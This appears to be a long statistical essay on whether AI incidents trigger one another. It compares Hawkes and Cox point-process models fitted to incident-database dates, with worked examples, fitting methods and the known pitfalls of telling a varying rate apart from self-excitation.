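The most direct study of triggering in AI systems, *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models the perception system of a single self-driving car, in which each module relies on the output of the one before. It distinguishes primary errors, which a module makes by itself, from propagated errors, which bad input triggers. For example, a detector makes a propagated error if it misses a car because the camera delivered a noisy image, but a primary error if it misses the car in a clear one.

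In their model, each module has a constant rate of primary errors, and every error in the preceding stage temporarily adds to the module's error rate. This effect fades exponentially, which they justify by the steady arrival of new sensor data that correct or override old mistakes. The model is related to the Hawkes process, but errors pass only downstream, so a cascade must end at the last stage and cannot grow without limit.

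The researchers first tested their fitting method on artificial data with known parameters. Each upstream error triggered 0.3 downstream errors on average, with a mean delay of 3.3 time units. Over 100 simulated records, each 5,000 units long, a standard method gave an average estimate of 0.29 downstream errors per upstream error. Their faster method cuts each record into segments and ignores triggering between them. With 100 segments, its estimate was 0.28. With 500, the estimate fell to 0.25 and the estimated rate of primary errors rose from about 0.48 to 0.53, because the method counted errors whose triggers lay in an earlier segment as primary.

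They then ran a physics-based driving simulation and injected errors into two object detectors, one using camera images and the other laser scans. The detectors passed their faulty results to a third module, which works out where the detected objects are. Four scenarios had constant clear weather, snow, rain or fog. In the other three, snow, rain or fog came and went, and errors were injected only between seconds 50 and 100 and between seconds 150 and 200. The injection probabilities ranged from 25% for the laser detector in snow to 60% for both detectors in fog. The researchers ran each scenario 30 times, for 200 seconds at 20 samples a second. They fitted the models to the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of errors in the last 20.

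The propagation model had the lowest average prediction error overall. Its advantage was clear in intermittent conditions but small in constant ones, where the error rate was steady and simpler models could follow it. However, it was compared only with standard reliability models whose rates were constant or changed smoothly, and none of these could jump when the fog arrived. The comparison did not include a Cox process whose rate switched with the weather, which would have been a harder test, so the result does not show that propagation predicts errors better than a varying rate does.

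The researchers injected the upstream errors themselves, so they can infer cause and effect more confidently than anyone who works from incident dates. But their events are missed detections seconds apart inside one simulated car, most of which would harm nobody. The study makes error propagation a credible mechanism within a system, but does not estimate how often one AI incident leads to another.

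### Why the events must be incidents

Suppose a robotaxi hits a pedestrian and eight newspapers cover the crash over the next two weeks. In a Hawkes model of the articles, the first would look like a background event and the other seven like its descendants. If every crash received the same coverage, seven eighths of all events would look like descendants, and n would be close to 0.9 even if no crash ever led to another. That figure would be badly wrong as a description of harm, though it could be useful for studying how news spreads. In *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017), for example, the events are posts, and the model is meant to capture follow-ups.

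The difference is large for autonomous vehicles. Abraham and colleagues found 75 autonomous vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025, with 565 reports, or 7.5 per incident. If the incidents were independent and all the reports on each appeared within a month, the dispersion index for monthly reports would be at least 7.5. It would be higher if a few crashes attracted most of the coverage. Across their two case studies, vehicles and deepfakes, they give variances 12 to 14 times the mean for what appear to be monthly counts of reports. When they counted vehicle incidents by the month they happened, the variance was 0.75 and the mean 0.62, an index of 1.2.

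Hardiman and Bouchaud's formula gives n of about 0.7 for the first set of figures and 0.09 for the second. The 0.09 may be due to chance, because independent incidents at a constant rate would usually give an index between about 0.75 and 1.25 over 128 months. Abraham and colleagues also found that a model with extra variance fitted hardly better than a Poisson model.

Grouping reports into incidents removes most of this problem, but mistakes in the grouping still matter. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, pooled records from three databases and used a language model to decide which described the same event. The model had to keep records apart in doubtful cases, because a wrong merge erases an incident whereas a missed merge leaves a duplicate. This rule is sensible for a catalogue but biases n upwards, since a duplicate with a slightly later date looks just like an offspring.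 If one incident in ten had an undetected duplicate in the same month, the index for otherwise independent incidents would be 1.18, almost exactly the value for vehicles.

Missing incidents lower the index and so bias n downward. If the database recorded one incident in ten at random, the formula would give n = 0.12 for a true branching ratio of 0.5, even with long windows. Composite entries like those Mengesha and colleagues found can record a whole cascade as a single event.

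## How are the two models combined and fitted to incident dates?

A Cox–Hawkes process is a Hawkes process whose background rate varies at random. It can model voice-cloning scams, for example, which could multiply both because more people use the software and because gangs copy one another. A Hawkes process with a constant background would leave out the growth in use, while the copying is missing from a Cox process.

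Mohler (2013), in *Modeling and estimation of multi-source clustering in crime and security data*, built such a model for weekly counts of crimes and attacks. Miscouridou, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Cox-Hawkes*, developed a version for events with exact times and places. AI incidents rarely have a useful location, and without one the intensity is

**λ(t) = exp(a + f(t)) + Σ nβe^(−β(t − tᵢ))**

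The first term is the background, where the constant a sets the typical level and f(t) is a random curve that moves it up and down. The values of f are jointly normal, so the background intensity is lognormal. The sum uses the exponential kernel from the previous section, with α written as nβ so that the branching ratio n appears directly. Setting n to zero gives a Cox process, and holding f constant gives a Hawkes process. Doing both gives a Poisson process with constant intensity.

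The two sources of clustering reinforce each other. Suppose the background events alone would have a dispersion index D, and cascades are short compared with the counting window. Each background event starts a cascade, and the rule for random sums gives an index for all events of

1/(1 − n)² + (D − 1)/(1 − n)

With n = 0.5 and D = 3.2, this comes to 8.4, the index of the invented Year B. Year B could therefore also have a moderately unsteady background and one triggered incident for each background incident.

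### Results on simulated events and crime data

Miscouridou and colleagues first simulated about 210 events with n = 0.5, and their fit gave plausible ranges that contained the true parameters. They then generated 100 records from each of the Cox, Hawkes and combined models, with an average of 300 events per record. They fitted all three models to every record and used each to predict the next ten events. The model that had generated the data always predicted best. On data from the Cox and Hawkes models, the combined model came second, though not always by a statistically significant margin.

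Their real data were 1,171 gunshots that acoustic sensors recorded in Washington DC in 2013. They estimated n at 0.73, with a 90% credible interval from 0.68 to 0.78, and triggered shots followed after about five minutes on average. The researchers conclude that 100 shootings trigger at most another 73, but this counts only the shootings triggered directly. Including those that follow from the triggered shootings, 100 background shootings would lead to about 270 more.

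| Model | Background | Triggering | Prediction error for gunshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | constant | none | 14.2 |
| Hawkes only | constant | yes | 8.14 |
| Cox only | varies at random | none | 7.90 |
| Cox–Hawkes | varies at random | yes | 7.33 |

The error combines distances in time and space, so its units have no simple meaning. Modelling either kind of clustering reduces the error by more than 40% compared with the Poisson model, and adding triggering to the Cox model reduces that model's error by a further 7%.

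These results are encouraging for gunfire but less informative about AI incidents. The sensors timed shots to the second and located them to within about 100 metres, and the location helps greatly in linking one shot to another. An incident database records a date for each incident, which is often approximate.

Mohler's model uses only time, so it is a closer template for incident dates. It attributes to triggering 55% of property crimes and 52% of violent crimes in one Chicago police beat, 50% of terrorist attacks in Northern Ireland, 23% of civilian deaths in Fallujah and 12% of attacks in Israel. The figure for Israel may not reflect any real triggering, because when Mohler fitted the model to a simulated Cox process with no triggering, it still attributed up to a sixth of the rate in busy periods to triggering.

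In another simulation, which did include triggering, Mohler's estimates of all five parameters fell within 14% of the true values. But those settings imply about 12,000 events, whereas the AI Incident Database has about 1,800.

### Scoring a set of parameters

To fit the model, an analyst needs a measure of how well any proposed background, n and β agree with the recorded dates. Cut time into slivers again. A sliver that contains an incident contributes a probability proportional to λ at that moment, and an empty sliver contributes one minus its small probability of an incident. Multiplying all of these together and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood for a record of length T:

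**log L = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt**

The sum is larger when the intensity is high at the times of the incidents. The integral is the total number of incidents expected under the model, so it penalises a high intensity at other times.

The three scams of 3, 8 and 10 March can be used to compare the combined model with a constant rate over the fifteen days up to 15 March. With a background of 0.2 a day, n = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the intensities just before the incidents are 0.200, 0.237 and 0.292, and their logarithms add up to −4.28. The expected number of incidents is 3 from the background and 1.15 from triggering, so the log-likelihood is −4.28 − 4.15 = −8.43. A constant rate of 0.2 a day fits better, with a log-likelihood of −7.83. Triggering raises the intensity before the second and third incidents, but this adds less to the log-likelihood than the extra 1.15 expected incidents subtract.

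### Priors on the background and the kernel

The likelihood alone cannot determine f. If the curve could take any shape, the best score would go to a background with a sharp spike on every incident date and almost nothing in between. A Gaussian-process prior prevents this by making such curves very improbable. Under this prior, the values of f at any set of times are jointly normal, and nearby times have similar values. Miscouridou and colleagues use the covariance

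Cov(f(t), f(u)) = ω² exp(−(t − u)²/(2ℓ²))

Here ω is the typical size of the swings, like s in the earlier tables, and ℓ is roughly how long a swing lasts. Mohler uses the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process instead, which gives rougher curves.

The triggering parameters need priors too. Miscouridou and colleagues give n a normal prior cut off at zero, which still allows values above 1, while Mohler treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. *Bayesian Analysis of Covariate-Driven Hawkes Processes with Application in Plant Epidemiology* (2026), a study of spores released by the apple scab fungus, sets separate priors on n and on the average delay, 1/β. This also makes sense for AI incidents, because it is easier to judge how many weeks a gang might need to copy a scam than to guess a decay rate. The prior on ℓ needs as much care, because a background rate that can change within days can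 account for most of the clustering that triggering caused.

### Sampling, and what it costs

Multiplying the likelihood by the priors gives the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each combination of background curve, n and β is given the data. The posterior has no simple formula, so analysts usually sample from it with a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm. The algorithm starts from a guess, proposes a small change, and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much it improves or worsens the fit. Mohler's version also uses the slope of the posterior to propose changes toward more plausible combinations. After thousands of steps, the sampled combinations approximate the posterior, and the middle 90% of the sampled values of n form a 90% credible interval.

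The samples also give the probability that each incident was triggered, averaged over all plausible parameters. *Scalable Bayesian inference for self-excitatory stochastic processes* (Holbrook, Loeffler and colleagues, 2020) calculated such probabilities for gunshots. Some algorithms instead give each event an unknown label that identifies its parent or marks it as background. The review *Advances in Temporal Point Processes* (2025) explains that fixing these labels splits the likelihood into a part for the background and a part for the kernel, each as easy to handle as a Poisson process.

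Two calculations account for most of the computation in each step. The figures below are for 1,800 incidents and a background rate that can change daily over ten years.

| Calculation | Direct method | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of earlier incidents | 1.6 million pairs | about 1,800 updates, with an exponential kernel |
| Probability of the background curve | about 49 billion operations, the cube of 3,650 days | a few thousand operations, with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process |

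An exponential kernel lets us compute the triggering from a running total. For the background, we can use a matrix that is almost all zeros, because each Ornstein–Uhlenbeck value depends on the past only through the value just before it. With these two shortcuts, Mohler ran 500,000 steps on 500 time points in under two hours on an ordinary dual-core processor.

The first shortcut doesn't work for events with locations. Holbrook and colleagues therefore split the pairs of events across many processor cores, which made the calculation more than 100 times faster and let them analyse over 85,000 gunshots. Miscouridou and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the background rate by training a neural network to produce approximate Gaussian-process curves. Neither technique is necessary for a model of AI incidents that uses only time.

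Liu, Miscouridou and Sulem (2026), in *Flexible and Scalable Bayesian Modelling of Spatio-Temporal Hawkes Processes*, replace sampling with a faster approximation that treats uncertainty about the background as independent of uncertainty about triggering. This would be risky for AI incidents. The two uncertainties are closely linked, because a higher background leaves fewer incidents to attribute to triggering, and ignoring the link would probably understate the uncertainty about n.

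### Changes for an incident database

The continuous-time model assumes that no two events happen at the same instant, but incidents often share a date. At the AI Incident Database's average rate for 2025, about 63% would do so by chance alone. If an analyst separates same-day incidents by an arbitrary second, the fit may wrongly show almost instantaneous triggering.

Brisley, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Multivariate Discrete Hawkes Processes*, faced a milder form of the problem with violent incidents in a secure psychiatric hospital. Staff had rounded most times to the nearest five minutes, and about 11% of events shared a five-minute slot with another. The researchers switched to a discrete-time Hawkes process, which models the count in each slot. For AI incidents, with a randomly varying background and days as slots, the count y_d on day d is a Poisson variable with mean

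**λ_d = E_d exp(a + f_d) + n Σ y_k β(1 − β)^(d − k − 1)**

The sum covers all earlier days k, and E_d is exposure on day d. The parameter β is now a fraction between 0 and 1, and the average delay is 1/β days. The model allows several incidents on one date because y_d can be any whole number.

Grouping incidents into time slots means that those in the same slot cannot trigger one another. If copies follow the original after five days on average, about 9% of direct offspring fall on the same day as their parent, 46% in the same week and 83% in the same month. A monthly model would therefore miss most of the triggering or wrongly attribute it to a varying background rate. Daily slots are better when the incident dates are precise enough.

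Incidents often lack an exact date. When a vague date is recorded as the first of a month, the fit should treat the true day as another unknown. At each step, the sampler can draw a day in that month, with days of high intensity more likely, and then update the other parameters. The interval for n then includes the uncertainty about the date. Statisticians have also developed likelihoods for Hawkes data known only as counts over intervals, which would suit incidents dated only to a month or a year.

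#### Exposure

Statisticians call the factor E_d an exposure offset. If robotaxis drive twice as many miles, the background doubles, and f describes only the change in incidents per mile. The formula doesn't scale the triggered part, which is debatable because more people will imitate a published scam script if more people have the software.

Good exposure data are scarce. Abraham and colleagues had California's records of autonomous miles for only 48 of the 128 months in their vehicle series. For deepfakes, they used the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub as a proxy, with older interest losing half its weight every 24 months. The background rate may not change in exact proportion to such a proxy. The apple scab study estimates the effect of each outside influence on the background, and treats an influence as negligible if a typical change in it alters the background by no more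 than about 10%. *Hawkes process with a diffusion-driven baseline* (2025) develops a formal test of whether a continuously observed influence has any effect.

Without exposure figures, the background rate still needs a trend. Mohler multiplied it by an exponential growth factor for Chicago's violent crime and for Northern Ireland, where the rate drifted over many years. A fit to the whole AI Incident Database would need something similar. Otherwise, the model would have to treat a decade of growth as one long random fluctuation in f.

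#### Incidents not yet in the database

The most recent days show too few incidents because many have not been entered yet. Abraham and colleagues estimate the distribution of reporting delays and scale up recent counts, multiplying the latest month's deepfake count by up to five. This is reasonable for a chart, but it would distort a Hawkes fit because, like duplicate entries, it inflates the dispersion index. Multiplying counts of independent incidents by five raises their index from 1 to 5.

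Keeping the counts as recorded and adjusting the model is safer. If p_d is the share of incidents from day d that should have reached the database by now, the recorded count has mean p_d λ_d. The sum over earlier incidents still omits unreported ones, so a careful analyst would also end the fit before the gaps become large. That could mean dropping a year or more of data, since AIID editors were still adding many 2025 incidents in the summer of 2026.

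### Checking and comparing fits

The time-rescaling test, a standard check, converts each gap between incidents into the number of incidents expected under the model during that gap. In the scam example, the five-day gap becomes 1.32 and the two-day gap becomes 0.63. If the model is correct, the converted gaps are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest difference between their distribution and the exponential one. For daily counts, the analyst first assigns each incident a random time within its day.

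Mohler's fit to Chicago's property crime passed this test comfortably. But a pass is less informative than a failure, because a flexible background adapts to the same dates used in the test. A Cox–Hawkes model can therefore pass even if it divides the incidents wrongly between background and triggering.

The analyst can also test the model by simulation. This means drawing parameters from the posterior, simulating an entire record, repeating both steps many times and checking whether the real record looks unusual among the simulated ones. For AI incidents, useful features to compare are the busiest month, the longest quiet stretch, the number of empty days and the correlation between neighbouring months. Brisley and colleagues compared observed and simulated gaps between hospital incidents in four-hour bands, and the observed values lay within the simulated range in all but one band.

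The fairest way to compare the models is to test them on data not used to fit them. The analyst fits each model to the earlier part of the record, then adds up the log-probabilities it gives to the later counts, each calculated using everything known before that day. For a Cox or Cox–Hawkes model, this means averaging over many possible future backgrounds, because fitting the background to the test period would give the model an unfair advantage.

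Brisley and colleagues held back the last 15% of their data to test their models. A Poisson model with a daily rhythm scored −4946.9. Adding self-excitation within each ward raised the score to −4742.0, a very large improvement, and the full model, which also allowed for excitation between wards and for alarms, reached −4736.4. None of these models let the background rate drift over weeks or months, so some of the apparent excitation may have come from changes in that rate.

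*Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) compared Hawkes and Poisson models of security alerts on computer networks. On a random 1% of the data, a Hawkes model had a higher likelihood than Poisson models with constant or varying rates. On the full data, the estimated excitation was much smaller, and the alerts behaved more like a Poisson process with a smoothly varying rate. Excitation was strongest in windows of one or two minutes and weakened quickly in longer ones.

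A comparison for AI incidents should therefore include all four models in the table above, with the same exposure, trend and delay correction in each. If Cox–Hawkes beats Hawkes but not Cox, the evidence for triggering is weak. The comparison should also test the shape of the kernel, because an exponential kernel is highest immediately after an incident, whereas a gang needs time to learn a scam and find victims. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, a model with a flexible kernel outperformed Cox–Hawkes when the triggering effect rose before it fell, but the simpler models did better when the true model was simple.

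### Attempts on AI incidents

Abraham and colleagues set Hawkes processes aside because "data sparsity precluded reliable Hawkes process estimation", as they explain in a footnote. They used a negative binomial model for the counts and separate methods to detect changes in level. For future work, they suggest testing Hawkes processes on both real and simulated incident data to find out where they are reliable.

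Their caution was justified for the two categories they studied. In the vehicle series, 57% of months had no incidents, and the deepfake series had only 296 incidents in 103 months. Brisley and colleagues left out hospital areas with fewer than 40 events because they could not fit an accurate model to so few. They also made all twelve wards share one decay rate, since separate rates for every pair of wards would have added 143 parameters. Sharing a decay rate across categories of AI incident might make it possible to fit categories that are too sparse to fit alone.

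Sparse data is less of a problem for the database as a whole, which has more incidents than the Washington study had gunshots. But a single n for the whole database would be hard to interpret, because it would average over kinds of incident whose mechanisms have little in common.

Nobody appears to have published even a Hawkes-only fit to AI incident dates. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a July survey, describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. The large-scale studies it cites cover recurring types of harm, gaps between developers' expectations and real effects, and how organisations respond. The closest application of a Hawkes process to AI is *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), which models how patents in eight areas of AI technology excite one another and interact with the public response. Its events are patent publications, so its estimates don't show whether one harmful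 incident leads to another.

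## Can incident dates tell a varying rate from self-excitation?

A Hawkes model fitted to AI incident dates could have an estimated branching ratio well above zero even if no incident had ever led to another. Greenwood and Yule met this problem in 1920 when they studied repeated accidents among women in British munitions factories. One group of 647 shell workers averaged 0.47 accidents each over five weeks, with a variance of 0.69, so more of them had several accidents than chance would explain. Some workers might have faced a higher risk throughout, perhaps because they used worse machines, or a first accident might have left a worker nervous and made a second more likely.

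To model the first possibility, Greenwood and Yule let the risk vary between workers according to a gamma distribution. The resulting negative binomial distribution fitted their data well. In 1943, Feller pointed out that the same distribution arises when each event makes the next more likely, which he called true contagion. In apparent contagion, differences in the underlying rate produce the same pattern.

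Even exact dates may not show whether incidents raise the rate of later ones. Suppose a category of AI incident has a constant but unknown rate, which an analyst describes with a gamma distribution averaging one incident a month. With a suitable spread, the expected rate after k incidents in t months is (2 + k)/(2 + t). Four incidents in the first month raise it to two a month, and a month without incidents lowers it to 0.67. Only the analyst's estimate changes, because the true rate is constant. In a second process, the true rate could itself follow this formula, so that each incident raises it. The two processes would produce any given sequence of dates with the same probability, so no test on a single record could distinguish them. Preventing an incident would make later incidents rarer in the second process but would not affect them in the first.

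Bartlett proved in 1964 that some cluster processes are also Cox processes. The shot-noise model of chatbot releases is an example, since it can be described either as a varying rate or as a set of clusters. A Cox process can also approximate a Hawkes process very closely, but an exact match is harder because triggered incidents can trigger others.

### The same counts from two mechanisms

Either self-excitation or a varying rate can produce monthly counts with a mean of 10 and a variance of 40. If cascades are short compared with a month, the long-window formula gives n = 1 − √(10/40) = 0.5. An average of five incidents a month would then come from the background, and earlier incidents would trigger the other five. A lognormal Cox process can have the same mean and variance without any triggering. Its variance is 10 + 100(exp(s²) − 1), which equals 40 when s is about 0.51.

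The two models do differ in skewness, which measures how far the busiest months stretch the distribution to the right. However, the skewness of a Cox process also depends on the type of random intensity:

| Model with mean 10 and variance 40 | Skewness |
|---|---|
| Cox process, gamma intensity | 1.11 |
| Hawkes process, n = 0.5 | 1.26 |
| Cox process, lognormal intensity | 1.57 |

The skewness of the Hawkes model lies between those of the two Cox models, so an analyst could use skewness to identify the mechanism only if they already knew the shape of the intensity. The estimate would also be too rough, since five years of monthly counts give a standard error of at least 0.3.

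The timing of the bursts can match as well, as in the example from Hawkes's original paper. Jung and Lee (2026), in *Common Signals, Spurious Cross-Excitation, and Identification in Multivariate Hawkes Processes*, give formulas for finding such pairs. Consider a Cox process whose intensity has mean Λ and variance v, and suppose the correlation between its values at two moments fades exponentially at rate κ. Define

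F = 1 + 2v/(κΛ)

This is the dispersion index over long windows. A Hawkes process with an exponential kernel then has the same mean and covariances if

**n = 1 − 1/√F and β = κ√F**

The scam example from earlier, with n = 0.5, β = 0.2 and an average of 0.4 incidents a day, has a Cox counterpart of this kind. Suppose nobody copies anyone, but the rate of scams jumps at random between 0.155 and 0.645 a day and stays at each level for 20 days on average. The variance of the intensity is 0.06 and κ is 0.1, so F is 4 and the formulas give n = 0.5 and β = 0.2. The two processes have the same average, the same dispersion index for every window length and the same correlation between any two periods, even though half the scams in the original example are copies.

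Slow changes in the rate are the most misleading, because F grows as κ shrinks. Jung and Lee describe a process with no triggering that averages one event a second. If its intensity has a standard deviation of 0.5 and its swings last about ten minutes, the matching Hawkes process has n = 0.94.

Statistics that involve three events at a time can in principle distinguish such pairs. Over 100-day windows, counts of the copied scams have a skewness of about 0.6, and counts of the uncopied ones about 0.2. But seven years of data contain only 25 such windows, so the standard error is roughly 0.5. Jung and Lee likewise found in simulations that third-order statistics can distinguish two matched processes but perform poorly when the common signal is weak. A likelihood that uses every date extracts more information, but it relies on the assumed form of the intensity and the kernel.

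### How growth passes for triggering

In the earlier two-year example, independent incidents averaged 19.4 a month in 2024 and 30.2 a month in 2025. A Hawkes model with a constant background can represent that step only as self-excitation. The estimate from the long-window formula depends on how the analyst divides the two years:

| Counting window | Dispersion index | Apparent n |
|---|---|---|
| Week | 1.3 | 0.11 |
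| Month | 2.2 | 0.32 |
| Quarter | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Year | 15 | 0.74 |

These values ignore sampling error. In the scam example, by contrast, the estimate levels off at the true value of 0.5 as the windows get longer. An estimate that keeps climbing therefore suggests drift, though a real kernel with a very long tail would also make the estimate keep climbing.

Researchers disagreed over this question in the work on S&P 500 futures described earlier. In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) fitted a Hawkes model with a power-law kernel to price changes in each two-month period from 1998 to 2011. They found n close to 1 throughout, which would mean that earlier price changes triggered nearly all later ones.

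Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, objected that activity varied too much from day to day for such a fit. They generated artificial data in which each trading day was a separate Poisson process with a constant rate, matched to that day's real number of price changes. The true n was zero, but the fitted value was around 1. When they left out unusually short trading days, it was still above 0.8. The standard check on the converted gaps between events did not reject the false model.

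Modest shifts in the background rate were enough to cause large errors. Filimonov and Sornette joined two simulated Hawkes records that both had n = 0.5 but whose background rates differed by 40%, and the fit to the combined record gave n = 0.9. The usual correction for a daily rhythm did not solve the problem, because it treats every departure from the average day as self-excitation. On 18 September 2007, for example, trading surged for a reason outside the market: the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates to 4.75% when investors expected 5%. A model corrected only for the average day would attribute much of that surge to earlier trades.

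Hardiman and colleagues attributed the rising n described earlier to the method in Filimonov and Sornette's previous work, which fitted exponential kernels to 30-minute windows. When they simulated a market with n = 1 and a long-lasting kernel, that method produced the same false rise. Each side could therefore reproduce the other's estimate from simulated data in which its own account was true.

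In their 2014 reply, Hardiman and Bouchaud accepted that n = 1 follows only if the market is a Hawkes process. They also noted that, over their longest windows, the constant-background model is expected to explain slow changes in activity. *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette, 2019) let the background vary, used a criterion that penalises unnecessary flexibility, and strongly rejected n = 1. That is good evidence against n = 1, but it does not settle how much triggering there is, because a flexible background can also account for clustering that triggering caused.

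The branching ratio n may also change over time. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, simulated records in which n was 0.65 except during one episode, when it was 1.35. Fitting a model with constant n to these records gave a median estimate of 0.96, although n averaged only 0.79 over time. A new type of scam could plausibly behave like this, spreading quickly until banks learn to stop it.

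AI incident data are at least as vulnerable to this error as the futures data. Recorded incidents grew by 55% in one year, more than the 40% difference that was enough to make the simulated fit wrong, and the record is far too short to average out such changes. A high n from a model with a constant background would therefore be almost no evidence of triggering.

### Harm or reporting?

Suppose an analyst did manage to separate a varying rate from triggering. It would still be unclear whether the bursts were in the harm or in the reporting, and all four combinations are possible:

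| | In the harm | In the reporting |
|---|---|---|
| **Varying rate** | A new chatbot attracts millions of users, and harmful answers increase with use. | A newspaper assigns a team to AI for six months and covers incidents that it would otherwise have missed. |
| **Triggering** | A gang reads about a voice-cloning scam and copies it. | Coverage of one false arrest prompts other victims to contact journalists. |

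Comparing Cox and Hawkes models can only distinguish between the rows. If the Cox model fits better, the cause could equally be the chatbot or the newspaper team. If the Hawkes model fits better, the gang may have copied a scam, or victims may have come forward about arrests that would have happened anyway. The comparison therefore does not show whether harm clusters.

The difference between a varying rate and self-excitation still matters for policy. Miscouridou and colleagues compare influenza that people catch from birds with influenza that they catch from one another. A model without human transmission might predict case numbers well, but it would be a poor guide to whether to cull poultry or isolate patients. For AI scams, taking down tutorials that describe a successful fraud would reduce copying but do little about a rise caused by better cloning software.

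The columns matter at least as much. If a burst of reports comes from the newspaper team, the right response may be to revise estimates of how many earlier incidents went unrecorded. It would be a mistake to treat the burst as a sudden failure of AI safety.

### What can break the tie?

The first requirement is that self-excitation be shorter-lived than changes in the environment. *The statistical physics of discovering exogenous and endogenous factors* (2020) finds that a model cannot separate the two otherwise. The Washington gunshots were a favourable case, because the fitted triggering took minutes while neighbourhood conditions change over days or months. Copying a scam may take weeks, about as long as a new tool takes to spread, so incident dates would probably not separate the copying from the tool's spread.

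It also helps to compare the explanations directly, as Sornette did with a temporary rise in n and a temporary surge in the background rate. In simulations where only the background rate surged, fewer than 1% led to a false detection of a period with n above 1. However, a wrong assumption about how long triggering lasts could still turn an outside surge into a false detection, and nobody has measured that duration for AI incidents.

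#### Outside events

The most useful precedent comes from cyber-risk insurance. In *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023) wanted to know how much of the clustering in cyber attacks comes from one attack leading to another, and how much from many attackers responding to the same newly published software flaw. Their model raises the intensity after each attack, as a standard Hawkes process does, and also after each disclosure of a flaw.

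They first tested the approach on simulated data with n = 0.71. Without the outside events, the fit gave n = 1.04. With them, it gave 0.69. They then fitted the model to the 2,528 attacks that Hackmageddon, a public database compiled largely by one expert, recorded for 2021. They tried three lists of software flaws:

| Outside events included | Number in 2021 | Estimated n |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.61 |
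| Flaws linked to attacks in Hackmageddon | 128 | 0.58 |
| Flaws that attackers are known to have exploited | 175 | 0.56 |
| Flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database with severity above 5 out of 10 | 17,829 | 0.36 |

With the largest list, the fitted parameters imply about seven attacks a day, of which about 2.4 come from the background, 2.0 directly from disclosures and 2.5 from earlier attacks. Without the disclosures, the model attributes 4.2 a day to earlier attacks. So a large part of what looked like contagion could have been a shared response to outside events.

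The remaining 0.36 may not be true contagion, and the model may overstate the effect of disclosures. It assumes a constant background rate and that the effects of attacks and disclosures fade at the same rate. The fitted effects last only about half a day on average, which is surprisingly short for the exploitation of a new flaw. A working-week rhythm shared by both databases could explain part of the result. The model also assumes that disclosures arrive independently of attacks, but a software company sometimes learns of a flaw because attackers have already exploited it.

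For AI incidents, the outside events could be releases of chatbots or voice-cloning tools, and daily user numbers could scale the background rate. Such measures would help more if they closely followed the common cause. Jung and Lee calculated the effect for two streams of events that respond to the same hidden signal but never influence each other. A model that omits the signal wrongly estimates that each event in the faster stream triggers 0.59 events in the slower one. Adding an outside measure with half the signal-to-noise ratio of either stream lowers this estimate to 0.45, while a measure with five times that of either stream lowers it to 0.15.

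They also warn that an outside measure can mislead if the events affect it. For example, a chatbot release would be a poor measure if the company brought it forward to fix a problem that earlier incidents had exposed. The size of the fall in n does not set an upper or lower limit on the share of clustering due to common causes.

#### Incident types and separate series

Splitting incidents by type could reveal a common cause. If reports of robotaxi crashes, false arrests and invented court citations all rise in the same month, extra press attention is a more likely explanation than copying. If only reports of voice-cloning scams rise, the cause could still be either a new tool or copying.

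But the order in which the types rise is weak evidence of influence. In Jung and Lee's example, the apparent effect is 0.59 events from the faster stream to the slower one and 0.22 in the other direction, although both true values are zero. A new chatbot might lead to false citations within weeks and to cases of emotional dependence months later. Someone who fitted a Hawkes model to both types could then wrongly conclude that the false citations caused the emotional dependence.

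Differences between incidents of the same type may be more informative. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (Reinhart, 2017) describes models in which each event has a "mark", such as an earthquake's magnitude, that can affect how many events follow it. For scams, the mark could record whether news coverage explained the method in enough detail to copy. If copying is common, detailed accounts should be followed by more similar scams than vague accounts published in the same month. A rate shared by all scams would not produce that difference. The comparison would still need to account for how widely each story spread, because a prominent story can also lead more victims to report similar scams.

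*Posterior concentration in spatio-temporal Hawkes processes* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, repeated, independent records of the same process can identify both the background rate and the kernel. The background rate peaks at the same times in every record, while chance cascades fall at different times. AI incidents have only one worldwide history, and countries do not provide independent records because they share products and news. A product that launches in different countries on different dates comes closer to an experiment. Incidents that followed each local launch would suggest a varying rate, while incidents that followed foreign news before the local launch would suggest copying or greater attention.

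#### Tracing the links

Direct evidence of who influenced whom is the strongest way to tell a varying rate from self-excitation. In the 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South Korea, Sornette used the dates of cases to estimate that patients in one hospital group infected about 3.9 others each, and that transmission collapsed by 28 May, before the number of cases peaked. Contact tracing, which identifies individual chains of infection, supported these estimates.

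Investigators could do something similar with a sample of AI scams. If they traced 100 randomly chosen cases and found that 15 copied an earlier recorded incident, they could estimate n at about 0.15, with a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.23, provided n had been fairly steady. The true value would be higher if some copies left no trace. Even so, those 100 case histories would be better evidence of how much copying occurs than the dates of all 1,800 incidents in the database.

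## How can discovery alone create bursts of reports?

Discovery creates bursts when something affects the reporting of many incidents together. For example, a newspaper may start covering a category of incidents it used to ignore, one disclosure may prompt another, or an investigator may find a batch of old incidents at once. Patchy or slow reporting does not by itself create bursts if each omission and each delay is independent of the others.

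### Independent omission and delay

Suppose the number of incidents in a month has a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and each incident reaches the database with probability p, whatever happens to the others. The chance that the database records k incidents and misses l is

e^(−μ) × μ^(k+l)/(k+l)! × (k+l)!/(k! l!) × p^k (1 − p)^l

The factor (k+l)! cancels, and the rest splits into two Poisson probabilities:

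[e^(−pμ) (pμ)^k / k!] × [e^(−(1−p)μ) ((1−p)μ)^l / l!]

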